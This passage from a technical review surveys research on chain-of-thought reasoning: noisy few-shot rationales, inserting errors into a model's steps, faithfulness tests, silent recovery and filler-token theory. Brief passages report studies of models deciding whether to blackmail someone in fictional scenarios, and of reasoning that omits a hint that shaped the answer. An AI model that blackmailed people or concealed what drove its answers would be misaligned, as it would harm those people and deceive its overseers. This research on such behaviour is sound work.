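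They also recombined the questions, rationales and answers of the three examples without altering any rationale. When each question came with another question's rationale and answer, accuracy on base 9 stayed at 45.5%. When the answer no longer followed from the rationale, accuracy fell to about 35%. So for this task it hardly mattered whether a rationale matched its question, as long as it showed how to add in base 9 and the answer followed from its steps. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' irrelevant rationales, which removed the whole gain, were about a different problem.

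### Where prior knowledge doesn't explain the damage

The next table gives accuracy on all five tasks at the highest noise level, which for base 9 means six inserted steps. (The base-9 scores differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.)

| Task | No examples | Sound | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
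| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Commands, same length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Commands, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 28.3 |

Across all tasks and noise levels, irrelevant steps cost between 1.4 and 19.8 points and inaccurate ones between 2.2 and 40.4.

The arithmetic rows fit the prior-knowledge explanation, but the others fit it badly. GPT-3.5 could hardly translate any commands without examples, so false steps, such as one that translates "left" as a right turn, should have misled it. Yet it kept about 60% of its gain. One likely reason is that each demonstration still ended with the correct sequence of actions, from which the model could learn the code. Prior knowledge also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore false statements about the facts it has to combine. GPT-3.5 already knew a good deal about family relations,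 but statements such as "grandson's daughter is brother" pushed it almost 12 points below its score with no examples.

A smaller comparison is kinder to the explanation. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 84.3% with no examples, 87.7% with sound ones and 84.3% with noisy ones. On Blocksworld, which requires a plan for restacking blocks, the scores were 2.0%, 25.0% and 13.0%. On a task of closing brackets in the right order they were 12.4%, 40.8% and 29.2%. Noise therefore cost about 12 points on each unfamiliar task and 3 on the familiar one, where the examples had added only 3 points in the first place. (That gain was only about ten questions out of 300, too few for a meaningful retained gain.)

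The models that gained the most from sound examples also lost the most when the examples contained errors. Sound examples raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-Pro on base 9 from 12.7% to 88.0%, but it dropped to 21.2% when each example contained four inaccurate steps. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored only 4.9% even with sound examples, so its small losses don't show that it is robust to errors.

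Adding more noisy examples helped or hurt depending on how many inaccurate steps each contained. With two inaccurate steps per example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on base 9 rose from 17.5% with one example to 25.6% with five. With six, it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. In Yang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, accuracy didn't drop much until there were far more than five faulty examples. The models and faults were different, but one would expect this difference in results if the model has less prior knowledge to rely on in base 9.

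### Repairing the examples

Zhou and colleagues told the model to review its previous answer, find problems and improve it. On base 9, this cut accuracy with sound examples from 46.4% to 24.3% and raised the average with inaccurate ones only from 13.1% to 14.8%. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of five answers, did better with sound examples (61.5%) but still reached only 18.5% with inaccurate ones, because voting can correct errors only when the model is usually right.

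A third method hid parts of the examples and asked the model to fill them in. It did surprisingly well on family relations, raising average accuracy from 32.8% to 56.3% when the examples contained inaccurate steps. But the model often dropped the noisy rationale and wrote only the answer, instead of restoring the hidden parts.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, CD-CoT, gives the model one example that is known to be sound. It has four stages:

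1. *Rewrite.* The prompt shows the sound example beside a noisy one and describes the second as having a "distracted explanation and correct answer". The model writes a new explanation modelled on the sound one. It does this five times for each of the three noisy examples.
2. *Select.* A program keeps the rewritten versions that still end in the known answer and picks two for each example at random.
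3. *Solve.* These versions form two different sets of three examples. The model gets each set together with the sound example and the test question, and makes five attempts in total.
4. *Vote.* The most common answer wins.

The second stage can't detect a bad step that leads to a good answer, and all the noisy examples already had good answers. Any cleaning of the steps therefore has to happen in the first stage.

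On base 9 with six inaccurate steps per example, the method raised accuracy from 6.0% to 48.4%. Its average improvement over all the noisy conditions was 17.8 points. That comparison is generous, because the ordinary prompt had neither the sound example nor the vote. A separate test on base 9 shows what each part contributed:

| Examples in the prompt | One attempt | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Three with six inaccurate steps each, one sound | 16.1 | 24.3 |
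| The same, with the noisy ones rewritten | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Four sound | 50.8 | 67.3 |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the examples, but the rewritten examples still fell well short of sound ones. The whole procedure used almost seven times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt, and it depends on a capable model. With four inaccurate steps per example, Gemini-Pro rose from 21.2% to 76.7% on base 9, while Mixtral went from 3.7% to 4.7% and Llama 2 didn't improve.

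### Mistakes that carry a label

In CD-CoT, the model learns that an explanation is faulty and replaces it. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, left the faulty explanation in the prompt and labelled it as wrong. One of their examples asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The correct explanation gives the calculations for 12 pages a week and 624 a year. The "wrong explanation" below it puts the same equations in the wrong places, so that James writes 624 pages a week and 12 a year. A program can make such wrong explanations by finding the numbers, equations and names in a correct one and shuffling them.

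They first tried five kinds of fault with an earlier version of GPT-3.5-turbo and four examples per prompt, and all five helped. On GSM8K, adding wrong explanations to the correct ones raised accuracy from 69.2% to 76.0% when the faults were subtle logical ones, and to between 78.8% and 80.2% when the wrong explanations were disordered or irrelevant. Disorder and irrelevance, which had hurt most in Wang and colleagues' unlabelled examples, helped more here than invalid reasoning did, perhaps because they are easier to recognise as mistakes. Automatically shuffled explanations produced gains of about 4 to 16 points across seven datasets.

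These gains are probably smaller than they look. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was a weak baseline, scoring below the answer-only prompt on three of the seven datasets. The new method's prompt also contained twice as many explanations, and a second correct explanation might have helped too.

Zhou and colleagues tried the same format on base 9, and their results give a rough estimate of how much the label helps. Accuracy was 24.8% with one sound example. Adding three examples with six inaccurate steps each lowered it to 16.1%, but when the prompt labeled those three as wrong, accuracy was 30.7%. The two prompts also differed in layout, so the label may not explain the whole difference. With only two inaccurate steps per example, the label made hardly any difference (37.2% against 36.5%). Still, labeling examples as wrong would not help a model that used demonstrations only for their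 format.

### Do newer models still learn from examples?

Most of these models are old. The two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo date from March and June 2023, Llama 2 and Mixtral from the same year, and the tested version of Gemini-Pro from January 2024. Base-9 addition is probably no longer unfamiliar to leading models, so repeating the experiment would require a rule that can't have appeared in their training data.

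Cheng and colleagues had found that strong newer models no longer gain from the usual demonstrations in mathematics. To test whether those demonstrations were too easy, they replaced them with solutions by two much stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. The new examples worked better than the old ones but seldom beat a plain instruction to reason step by step. Even quite small models could do without examples, as LLaMA3.2 gained from them with 1 billion parameters but not with 3 billion.

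Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Their error counts make that doubtful for LLaMA3.1-8B. It got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same questions. The examples changed many answers but didn't improve them overall. The choice of baseline can also reverse the measured effect of examples. This happened with five examples in arithmetic when Ariel and colleagues compared chain of thought with forced direct answers instead of requested ones.

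Worked examples can lower the accuracy of models trained for long reasoning. *From Harm to Help* tested Qwen3 models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, using the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each question, a search program found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with their full reasoning traces. One example lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. On GPQA, accuracy fell 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. Several of these models had learned from traces in this style, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the losses.

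The paper attributes the model's errors to copying and a failure to transfer the method. Its illustration of copying is unconvincing. The demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model then claims, in a problem about divisibility by 22, that the digits in odd and even positions both add up to 18. That claim is true, because the digits total 36, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, and no other split is possible. At worst, the model copied a correct result without proving it. The illustration of failed transfer is better. The question forbids choosing a chair if both its neighbours are chosen, which rules out three in a row, but after an example about forbidden pairs, the model ruled out any two adjacent chairs.

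To prevent copying, the paper's remedy has the model compare the two problems, extract whatever method carries over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the old trace. On AIME, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.0% without examples to 48.0%, and further rounds of self-revision raised it to 51.3%. But the same model reached 52.0% without examples by voting over 32 attempts, which took a roughly comparable amount of computation by the paper's estimate, so much of the improvement could come from the extra computation.

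Reasoning traces can be useful examples for models that don't already write them. When Yang and colleagues gave long traces to the base version of LLaMA3.1-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 26.8% with short human-written examples to as much as 46.2%. Pushkin and colleagues describe the general pattern as a trade-off between guidance and distraction, in which examples mostly distract a model that needs little guidance.

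Examples still help even very recent models when the prompt contains something they couldn't otherwise know. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to work out from the prompt how a set of fruit names was arranged in a network, then name the fruit two steps to the right. They were told not to explain their answers, and replies could be at most 16 tokens long. GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, improved substantially with examples and scored above 80% with 32 of them. This shows that strong models can still learn a rule from a prompt, but because the examples had no written steps, it doesn't show how the models would react to faulty reasoning.

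*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) comes closer, since its examples do include rationales. It reports that the examples raised the average score for predicting disease from 0.563 to 0.648, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also changed what the model focused on. When one 8-billion-parameter model predicted dementia, its answers mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases with examples and 13% without. A model that follows the rationales in choosing its evidence would have little protection if they pointed to the wrong evidence.

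## Changing the model's own reasoning before it answers

Researchers also alter the steps a model writes for itself and check whether its answer changes, because experiments on prompts can't establish whether those steps have to be correct.

### How the intervention works

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked what percentage of "Huhulians" own at least four TVs, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The test has four steps:

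1. The model writes its reasoning. It takes 24% of 30%, gets 7.2% and chooses option D.
2. The experimenter keeps the text up to a chosen step and puts a mistake in that step, here 20% instead of 24%.
3. The model continues from the altered text. It takes 20% of 30% and gets 6%.
4. The experimenter compares the new answer with the old one. No option offers 6%, and the model chooses C, 4.67%.

A changed answer shows that the altered text affected the output. It doesn't prove that the model originally used that step to find its answer, because a model could have the answer before it starts reasoning and still follow an inserted mistake. Cutting the reasoning short is harder to interpret because it also removes information. *CRoS* (2026) illustrates this problem in models trained to make their answers more sensitive to such changes. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a cut wrote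 less informative reasoning, and those rewarded for changing their answers after an inserted mistake explored and corrected themselves less.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. Among the TV options, 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A model that followed the mistake and then picked the closest option would have given the original answer, and the test would have counted the mistake as harmless. It therefore helps to read what the model writes after the fault, where there are three main outcomes:

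| What the model does | What this implies about the altered step |
|---|---|
| Follows the error to a wrong answer | The answer depended on its content |
| Notices the error and corrects it | The model used the content, at least to check it, but didn't need it to be right |
| Answers correctly without mentioning the error | The model may have ignored the step, or corrected it without writing so |

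### Early results by task and model size

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks, where its reasoning averaged four sentences. In "early answering", they cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In "adding mistakes", they altered one sentence, as in the TV example. They plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. The last two columns give the area above that curve, which is 0 if the answer never changed.

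| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
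| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra and less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. The model relied most on its steps on the tasks where it did worst without them. But the steps could change many answers without improving accuracy much, as on LogiQA, where accuracy rose by only one point.

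In two further tests, rows of dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the benefit didn't come from the exact wording.

Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the answer also depended less on the steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier, likely because a capable model can often answer an easy question directly. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning, so small size alone doesn't make a model depend on its steps.

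### Following an error, correcting it or passing over it

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used the three outcomes to classify what a model writes after a fault. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard they used verbal faults, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one.

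| Task | Usual accuracy | Right answer, error not mentioned | Error corrected | Error followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for it. This was also true within MMLU, where all subjects had the same faults and four-option format. It followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Some wrong answers on hard tasks may have had another cause, because a model that gets a hard question right once can fail on a second attempt.

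One of Jia and Mu's comparisons suggests that the type of fault matters, although they conclude that it hardly matters next to the difficulty of the task. When they altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of the errors. It followed between 18.6% and 24.2% of verbal faults on that task and two other computational ones. A wrong number in a long calculation seems to be much harder to recover from than a false claim about the answer.

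It is also uncertain how often the model corrected an error and how often it passed over it. Another language model classified the responses, and the share of right answers that didn't mention the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. The version that agreed best with two human readers gave 89.2%, so most recoveries probably happened without any mention of the error. The share of errors that the model followed didn't depend on these instructions.

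When a model reaches the correct answer without acknowledging an error in its reasoning, that doesn't prove it ignored the faulty step. Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length, then give the answer in a separate response. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four such models. In one case, the reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the response gave the correct answer, $18.

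Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces most often recovered silently, giving the right answer without correcting the error in their reasoning. On GSM8K they did this in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in under 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered openly more often than silently. The rates were 42.7% and 20.1% on GSM8K, and 81.9% and 10.8% on a harder set of competition problems.

The models could have solved the problem afresh in the response, so Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The silent recoveries persisted. The answer must therefore have come from the reasoning text, but that text may restate the numbers in the problem, so the models could still have solved it afresh. Phan and colleagues also found a consistent difference in the models' internal activity between responses that recovered from an error and those that followed sound reasoning.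 Strengthening this difference made the models better at finding mistakes, and weakening it made them worse. This is fairly good evidence that the models detect errors that their responses don't mention.

When the four models reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without any interference, they corrected it in their response only 5% to 11% of the time. A model would hardly ever make an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 itself, and it has already failed to notice the mistakes it does make, so recovery rates from inserted errors probably overstate how well models cope with their own. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that, without any interference, even models trained only on valid traces sometimes wrote invalid reasoning next to a right answer.

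### Wrong steps in a supplied solution

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models, including several leading ones from late 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a GSM8K solution that it hadn't written itself and asked it to finish.

| Fault in the supplied solution | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| One false equation | 18.0 |
| A change of units, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 |
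| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 |

A false equation hurt small models most. Ministral 3B lost 58 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 56, while GPT 5.2 lost 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. With 100 problems per test, differences of a few points mean little. In a problem about buttons, GPT-4o-mini used the false equation 42 + 14 = 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a solution containing 40 − 7 = 89, labeled the number a typo, recalculated it and answered correctly. A less obvious error might have misled the larger models more often.

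The tiny loss from irrelevant additions is weak evidence that models resist distraction, because Aravindan and Kejriwal left the whole correct solution in place and scattered the remarks through it. Their example asks for Rachel's age, and the text includes both the line that works out the answer, 19, and a remark that 19 is her favourite number. A model could copy the answer even if it had no resistance to distraction.

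### Irrelevant thoughts in reasoning models

When irrelevant text takes the place of useful reasoning, it can do far more damage. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put unhelpful text at the very start of a model's reasoning and let the model carry on from there. They used four kinds:

- rambling with no content, such as "let me break this down step by step";
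- reasoning about an unrelated question, for instance photosynthesis in place of a polynomial;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- a complete but wrong solution to the right question.

The main tests covered mathematics, science and coding problems and used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy. Unrelated reasoning, wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question lowered it the most. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

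The larger models could recognise the unrelated reasoning they failed to recover from. When Yang and colleagues showed them the same text and asked whether it addressed the question, these models almost always judged correctly that it didn't. They were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, which is harder because it requires checking the working.

Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's attempts after a short unrelated opening, 30 successful and 30 failed. In 16 of the successes, the model identified during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In 9 it returned to the right question only in its response, and in 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the unrelated problem. It nearly always checked its work at some point, but it checked the solution to the wrong problem.

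Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the unhelpful text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but accuracy in these cases still reached at most about half its normal level. For other kinds of unhelpful text, the gain was 2 to 13 points. A general instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

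Larger models weren't more accurate after short unrelated openings. The smallest of the five was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, also found that scores on ordinary tests didn't predict how well a model recovered. They interrupted each of 15 models at various points in its own reasoning and inserted the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question. The recovery rates below come from questions that every model had solved in all eight of its normal attempts, so the rates would be close to 100% without the interruption.

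| Model | Normal accuracy, maths | Recovery, maths | Recovery, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 54.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

Average recovery was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Larger Qwen3 models recovered less often than smaller ones, but the R1-Qwen models showed no such trend. Training probably matters more than size, since AM-Thinking-32B had the best normal accuracy in mathematics and almost the worst recovery.

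Li and Goyal also tested the reverse. They took problems that ten of the models could rarely solve alone and gave those models a correct but unfinished solution by a stronger model. On the mathematics problems that all ten could rarely solve alone, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time with this help. Models can thus fail to use good steps they didn't write, as well as fail to reject bad ones.

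### Why recovery rates differ so much

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, report much better recovery. They tested nine reasoning models on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. At five points in a model's reasoning, from 10% to 90% of the way through, they made one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. The model then continued eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five answers were right. Most scores were near perfect, though early changes did more harm than late ones and the smallest model did worst.

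The size of the fault probably explains much of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues mostly changed a single paragraph and kept all of the model's own earlier reasoning. Yang and colleagues removed that reasoning entirely, and their faulty text could be as long as a complete solution. Returning to the problem should be easier for a model when more of its own sound reasoning remains.

Some of the inserted "wrong" steps may also have been right. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N. The step given as an example of an error amounts to 500 + N = 9N − 12, which is the correct equation and leads to the right answer, 64. A language model wrote these steps, so other supposed errors may have been harmless too.

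Two other measurements of theirs suggest that models find irrelevant text harder to handle than a wrong step. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32%, while a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53% to 665%. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a harmless change. On the logic problems, they also tried adding "Wait" after the change. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points on average when the change was an unrelated line of reasoning early on, so without the added word the models must have failed on at least a fifth of these problems. After an early wrong step, the gain was 0.9 points.

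The difference resembles the one in prompts, where Wang and colleagues' model copied irrelevant reasoning much more readily than invalid reasoning. A wrong step about the right problem conflicts with the question and the surrounding steps, which gives the model something to correct. Unrelated reasoning can be internally consistent, so a program that continues text may tend to continue it. The models tended to recover from a Wikipedia paragraph, writing more but reaching the right answer, perhaps because the paragraph doesn't look like reasoning.

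Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help recovery. They normally made up about 15% of sentences and became much more common after an irrelevant or wrong insertion. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning cut them to about 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the faults. Lanham and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because their model's four-sentence explanations contained few expressions of doubt. The rewording is not quite comparable with the faults, because it affected everything the model had written so far, while most of the faults affected one step.

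### Which parts of the reasoning matter

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that which sentences matter most depends on how importance is measured. The researchers studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model working on ten difficult mathematics problems. They first had the model answer 100 times immediately after each sentence and compared these answers with those it gave one sentence earlier. By this measure, sentences containing calculations mattered most.

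They then let the model finish its reasoning, either with a given sentence S in place or with a different sentence T that the model wrote instead. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ]

where p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place, p(A′) is the distribution with T, and D_KL again measures how much the two differ. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. Once a model has decided on a method, it will often carry out the same calculation even if someone removes the sentence that contained it. This may be one reason why models recover from a single wrong sum, but the replacement sentences were the model's own alternatives rather than errors, so the study doesn't test that directly.

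Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed the beginning, middle or end of long reasoning traces and had a model answer again. Removing the middle changed the answers least. They then replaced each segment with model-written text and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the original answer.

| Segment replaced | Perplexity of the original answer |
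|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Beginning | 1.56 |
| Middle | 1.52 |
| End | 1.58 |

Replacing the middle preserved the model's confidence in the answer, while replacing the beginning or end slightly reduced it. A perplexity of 1.54 corresponds to a typical probability of about 65% per token, and 1.58 to about 63%. The result suggests that the middle of a long trace contains a lot of redundant text. It doesn't show that errors there are harmless, because the replacements weren't deliberately faulty.

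The end of a reasoning trace may matter mainly because it tends to state the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph turned 40% to 64% of right answers into wrong ones, even though the model still had all the paragraphs. In 28% to 42% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting a step instead turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 5% to 16% of cases.

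In chemistry, too, individual claims can matter less than the reasoning as a whole. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) examined claims about which functional groups a molecule contains. Functional groups are small clusters of atoms that shape how a molecule behaves. Corrupting these claims in the trace changed 1% to 11% of answers, while corrupting the same information in the question changed 16% to 78%. Swapping the entire trace changed about 30% of correct answers.

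All these edits may understate how much reasoning affects answers, because they often insert text that the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in fictional scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting handwritten sentences, such as expressions of doubt, had little effect on the decision. Inserting sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail or reporting completely. The models more often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overrode them. An answer that stays the same after someone inserts unnatural text is therefore weak evidence that the content of the reasoning doesn't matter.

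### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Stated reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models demonstrations that favoured a particular answer, and the models gave answers consistent with that bias but explained them in other ways. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Jia and Mu, found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Even when reasoning leaves out such an influence, its steps may still affect the answer. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to answer incorrectly. For each question, they chose reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved its opening sentences into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they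 moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint could therefore affect the answer through steps that didn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint.

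## What intermediate tokens contribute with and without meaning

Altering a step tests whether its content affects the answer, but doesn't measure how much the model gains from writing anything at all. If extra tokens help regardless of their content, a wrong or irrelevant step could still be better than none. Experiments with filler tokens, such as dots or counting sequences, isolate this benefit by removing the content.

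### Parallel and serial computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, the model computes one vector (a list of numbers) for every token so far, using the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The last token's vector in the final layer determines the next token. For a text of K tokens, a model with L layers therefore computes K vectors per layer, and the L layers run one after another.

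Adding M dots to a question of K tokens gives the model K + M vectors per layer, but the number of layers, L, stays the same. The model can therefore do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations that each depend on the previous result. Written steps allow longer chains because the model turns a result from its top layer into a token and reads that token at its bottom layer. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) estimate that M written tokens allow roughly M × L operations in series. In their 24-layer model, that would be about 240 operations for ten written tokens, compared with 24 for ten meaningless ones.

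A dot can't extend the chain because it is the same dot whatever the model has computed. Later positions can use the vectors computed at the dot, but only in higher layers. A result that first appears in layer 20 is available only from layer 21 upwards, so the model has only the remaining layers in which to use it. If the model instead writes the result as "282", later positions can use the number from the first layer.

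### What the theorems establish

Expressivity theorems describe which problems a transformer could solve with suitable weights. They often compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input size. These circuits can include gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on.

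According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside the complexity class TC⁰. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ excludes some step-by-step problems, such as finding the result of a long series of shuffles or checking whether a path connects two points in a network.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain from written steps depends on how many the model may write. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found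 that even a transformer with a constant number of layers and limited numerical precision can reproduce any circuit's output if it writes enough steps. Proofs of this kind typically have the transformer imitate a simple machine by carrying out one operation, recording the machine's state in tokens, and reading them back for the next operation.

Filler tokens don't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer reading n tokens. Adding nᵏ dots makes the circuit larger, but its size is still polynomial in n and its depth is still constant.

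Dots may still help with problems inside TC⁰ that require checking many combinations, since each dot can provide room to check one. But even within TC⁰, dots can be a very inefficient substitute for written steps. To find out whether 1011 contains an odd number of 1s, a model can write the running result after each digit (odd, odd, even, odd), which takes one step per digit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that with dots alone, the number needed for this task grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length. The proof covers an idealised transformer in which each attention operation picks out a single position, so it doesn't set an exact limit for real models.

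These theorems do not establish that training will find the right weights. They also concern problems of growing size, and a deep model may solve a small serial problem without intermediate tokens. Most importantly for faulty reasoning, the proofs rely on steps that record the state correctly. They show how correct steps can help, but provide no reason to expect the same help from false ones.

### Training models to use dots and pauses

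Pfau and colleagues tested dots on a problem called 3SUM. The model is given a list of multi-digit items and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With the items 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. One way to solve it is to add every pair and look for a third item that completes the sum. The pairs don't depend on one another, so a model can add them in parallel.

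The researchers trained a small transformer, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters, on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 items, it scored 66% without extra tokens, close to guessing, and 100% with dots. To check that the dots were useful, they retrained only the model's last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. It reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

But the model needed very specific training to learn to use dots. Half its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written sums of pairs, in a fixed order that suited parallel calculation. When it trained on dots alone, its accuracy with 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than direct answering. Pfau and colleagues also tried written steps in which later calculations depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. With those steps, the model did not benefit from dots in eight of nine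 runs.

In a second task, the model had to undo a change to the digits and then count the pairs that added up to zero. It scored 78.7% when it answered directly, 95.1% with written steps and 93.6% with filler, which here was the input repeated with dots in between. Filler therefore gave 91% of the improvement that written steps did, but the task was chosen because parallel computation could solve it.

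Goyal and colleagues trained more general models to use a "pause" token. They inserted it at random in 10% of the positions in the pretraining text, then put 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer during fine-tuning and testing. The table gives scores for their 1-billion-parameter model with whichever number of pauses worked better.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses from fine-tuning on | Pauses from pretraining on |
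|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
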